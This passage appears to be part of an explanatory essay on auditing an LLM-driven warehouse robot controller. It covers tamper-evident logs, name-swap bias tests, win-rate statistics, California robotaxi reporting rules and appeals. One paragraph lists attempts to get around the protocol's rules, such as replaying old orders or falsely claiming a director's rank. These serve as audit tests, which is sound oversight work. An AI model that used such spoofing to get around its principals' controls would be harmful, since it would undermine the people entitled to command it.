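The controller can make tampering easy to detect by adding a fingerprint to each record, a short code calculated from the record before it. Changing one record then changes the fingerprints in all the later ones, and anyone who saved a recent fingerprint can spot the difference. This doesn't catch an order that the controller never logged, so each commander should also get a numbered receipt for every order.

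### Did the fleet follow the rule, and was it the right rule?

Suppose an engineer who is fixing something else lowers the minimum value of a traffic plan from 3 to 1. The fleet switches from plan Z to plan X, which is worth only 1 to restocking. An auditor who compares the log with the new version of the rule finds that the controller applied it correctly.

But the warehouse had promised every manager a plan worth at least 3, and the director never approved the change. The auditor missed both problems by checking only whether the fleet followed its rule. An auditor needs the contracts and the results of many decisions to check whether the rule treats commanders as promised. Finding out whether anyone legitimately adopted the rule requires the history of changes, the approvals, and evidence that the approvers had the authority to give them.

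A rule that was adopted fairly can also turn out to treat people unfairly. All three managers might agree to "first come, first served" and discover a month later that it favours whoever starts work earliest. They would then have good reason to change the rule, even though nobody had broken it or imposed it.

The log is by far the easiest of these to check, since a program can do most of the checking. I expect many audits to check only the log, and a company could then advertise a perfect score for following a rule its customers never accepted.

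### Tests from outside the model

An auditor can learn a lot by sending orders to a copy of the controller that runs simulated robots, without looking inside the language model.

One test is to take a past conflict between two equal commanders, dispatch and restocking, over a job that either could have ordered, and swap their names. Everything else stays the same, including the position of each message in the prompt, which can itself change a model's choice. If names don't matter, the same job should win before and after the swap. Suppose that happens in 70 of 100 conflicts. In the other 30, the same name wins both times, dispatch in 24 and restocking in 6. Randomness in the model's output will produce some cases like these, but they should split about evenly between the two names. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen by chance only about once in 700 tests.

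A rule written in code should pass this test every time. The model that interprets the messages might still fail it, for instance by reading "soon" as ten minutes when dispatch writes it and as an hour when restocking does.

The auditor can also reword an order more forcefully. "Please move these pallets by noon" and "Move these pallets by noon, I'm not asking again" contain the same facts and should get the same treatment. An auditor can easily spoil this test by accidentally adding a fact, as in "Move these by noon or we lose the customer", which a good controller might be right to respond to.

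To test whether job titles affect whose orders the fleet follows, the auditor changes the technician's title to regional vice-president but keeps each person's authority the same. The auditor has to run this test on the model the fleet uses, because contradictory titles clearly hurt only one of the four models in the Muses-Bench test.

Replaying past conflicts shows whether the controller still makes the decisions in its log. The auditor should restore the fleet's recorded state before each conflict, because a single changed decision leaves the robots in different places, and the rest of the day can't then be compared with the log. Replay is also a good way to test a new rule before adopting it. If the new rule would have reversed 50 of last month's decisions, and 45 of those reversals would have hurt returns, the returns manager should be told before the rule is adopted.

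An auditor should also try to get around the rules. Earlier versions of MPAC went through five rounds of independent audit, and Qian and colleagues responded to the findings with 66 tests that attempt to bypass the protocol's rules. In the warehouse, such tests would include replaying an old order, falsely claiming the director's rank, and booking a lift after the manager's authority over it has ended.

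### When one manager wins 58% of the time

Managers will probably start by counting wins. Suppose dispatch and restocking clash over the lift so often that the warehouse adds a rule that the job with the earlier deadline goes first and a random draw settles ties. After 400 clashes, dispatch has won 232, or 58%.

If each clash were a fair coin toss, the standard error, which measures how much the percentage typically varies by chance, would be

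√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. Dispatch is 8 points above an even split, which is 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 600 tries.

So the managers can be fairly confident that the clashes weren't fair coin tosses. But the rule never said they would be. Dispatch loads trucks, and its jobs may simply have earlier deadlines:

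| Whose deadline was earlier | Clashes | Dispatch won |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch's | 132 | 132 |
| Restocking's | 68 | 0 |
| Neither | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 232 |

Here the controller followed the rule in every case, and the whole 58% comes from the mix of requests. An auditor can check this by comparing only clashes that were alike in everything the rule is supposed to consider. In the 200 such ties, dispatch won exactly half. This is reassuring, but the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a small bias could still go unnoticed.

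Matching can also expose a bias that doesn't show in the total. Suppose dispatch had the earlier deadline in 70 clashes and restocking in 130, and dispatch won 130 of the 200 ties. Dispatch would then have won 200 of the 400 clashes, exactly half, but 65% of the ties, which is 4.2 standard errors above half.

If the controller uses a language model to score each job's urgency, and the model scores dispatch's jobs too high, an auditor who matches on those scores will miss the bias. Truck bookings are safer to match on than deadlines that managers typed in. The name-swap test avoids much of this problem because it compares each conflict with itself.

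The standard error also assumes that the clashes are independent. If each late truck sets off four clashes in a row that all go the same way, 400 clashes contain about as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error is then 5 points and dispatch's lead is only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

### What California makes robotaxi companies report

Robotaxi companies in California already have to report some of what an auditor would need. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The California DMV's regulation requires the officer to record the alleged violation, its date, time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the self-driving system was on. The notice doesn't have to identify whose instructions the car was following, but the DMV can ask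 the company for audio and video of the officer's whole interaction with the car, along with the steering and braking commands. Those records could show what the officer ordered and what the car did.

After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration papers. The company must then report itself to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the incident as dangerous. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a company that misses the deadline could lose its permit. But the California State Assembly's paper finds it unclear how police could confirm that the DMV had received a notice. The regulation requires officers to send the DMV a copy directly when they issue a notice without stopping the car, and doing the same after traffic stops would be an easy fix.

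The notices carry no set penalty. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 1246, will expose companies to local penalties of up to $10,000 when their cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. Companies and fire departments will both want a reliable record of when the obstruction began.

Companies with cars in service also file quarterly reports on cars that got stuck in a traffic lane until a person drove or retrieved them. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires these reports monthly for driverless testing. They include how long the car was stopped, what the company tried before someone took over, and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle. The reports are useful for counting obstructions, but they leave out a car that ignores a firefighter for five minutes and then drives off by itself.

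Each car must also have a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form nobody can edit, and the company must keep the data for three years. This rule doesn't cover incidents without a collision. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and its cars hit nothing, so the collision rule alone wouldn't have required it to keep the sensor data.

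Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that Waymo issued two federal recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. A lane closure and an officer's hand signal are both orders. An auditor would want to know whether the cars failed to recognise them, which is a perception problem, or recognised them but gave something else priority, which is an arbitration problem. The DMV can ask, and its information requests can cover every similar incident, the contributing factors and the software version. The software version is the closest item in the regulation to the version of the priority rule.

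### Flight recorders for robots

Researchers have wanted a recorder that covers more than collisions for years. *The case for an ethical black box* proposes that all robots continuously record their sensor data and relevant internal status, like an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators can find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes versions built and tested for two small research robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. Winfield and three co-authors (2022) then offered a first draft of an open standard for social robots, covering sensor data, movements and control decisions.

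A recorder like this would help a fleet's auditor, particularly since it covers near misses as well as accidents. But a robot's own recorder might show only that robot 7 turned round in aisle 4 because the fleet controller sent a new route. The controller's log would contain the reason for the new route and the manager responsible, so the auditor needs both records, with matching order numbers.

### Appeals

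Commanders can't appeal a decision they don't know about, so the controller should notify the loser of each conflict which step decided it and how to challenge the result. The fleet should keep following the decision during an appeal, because otherwise any manager could block a rival's job by filing one.

The truck has usually left by the time anyone hears the appeal, so a sensible remedy is to give the losing commander back the lost robot-hours later. Repeated mistakes of the same kind should also lead to a correction in the software.

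Where an appeal goes should depend on the complaint. If restocking thinks the controller misapplied the rule, a technician can replay the decision and often settle the matter in minutes. A complaint that the rule itself is unfair has to go to the people who adopted it. If restocking objects to the director's override, somebody other than the director should hear the case.

The California DMV's procedure is weak on that last point. A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the department's director or an employee the director appoints hears the case. A company may at least be able to take a public agency to court afterwards. Tenants who share a warehouse should name an outside arbitrator in their contract before a dispute arises.

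The controller has to keep its log until after the time limit for appeals has passed. If tenants see their results only once a quarter and the controller deletes log entries after 30 days, most of the entries will be gone before tenants think to ask for them.

### Keeping rivals' orders secret

Qian and colleagues want each principal to be able to verify independently what happened and who decided it. Rival tenants have good reason to resist this, because a month of lift bookings could show a competitor which products are selling.

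A reasonable compromise is to give the auditor all the records and each tenant only its own, plus the fact about the rival's order that decided the conflict, such as an earlier deadline. If only two tenants share the building, each will know whose order it was but not what was on the pallet. The auditor could release fuller records after six months, when they are worth less to a competitor.

Public reporting has the same problem. Robotaxi companies file quarterly data on their passenger services with the California Public Utilities Commission. Platform Aeronaut, which tracks these filings, warns that they may omit vehicle numbers, trip details or entire tables while confidentiality claims are under review, so its vehicle count is only a minimum.

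### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the company that runs the fleet has a reason to go easy on it if the auditor hopes for next year's contract. The company is still the obvious one to pay for the audit, since it has the logs and the software. There is good evidence from environmental auditing that who hires and pays the auditor matters. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered.

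Tenants could copy most of this cheaply. Each could pay into a fund in proportion to its robot-hours, and they could draw the auditor's name from a list they had all approved. The biggest tenant would pay the most but get no extra say in the choice. For individual appeals, charging the loser the full cost would deter small tenants, so a modest deposit, refunded if they win, would be better.
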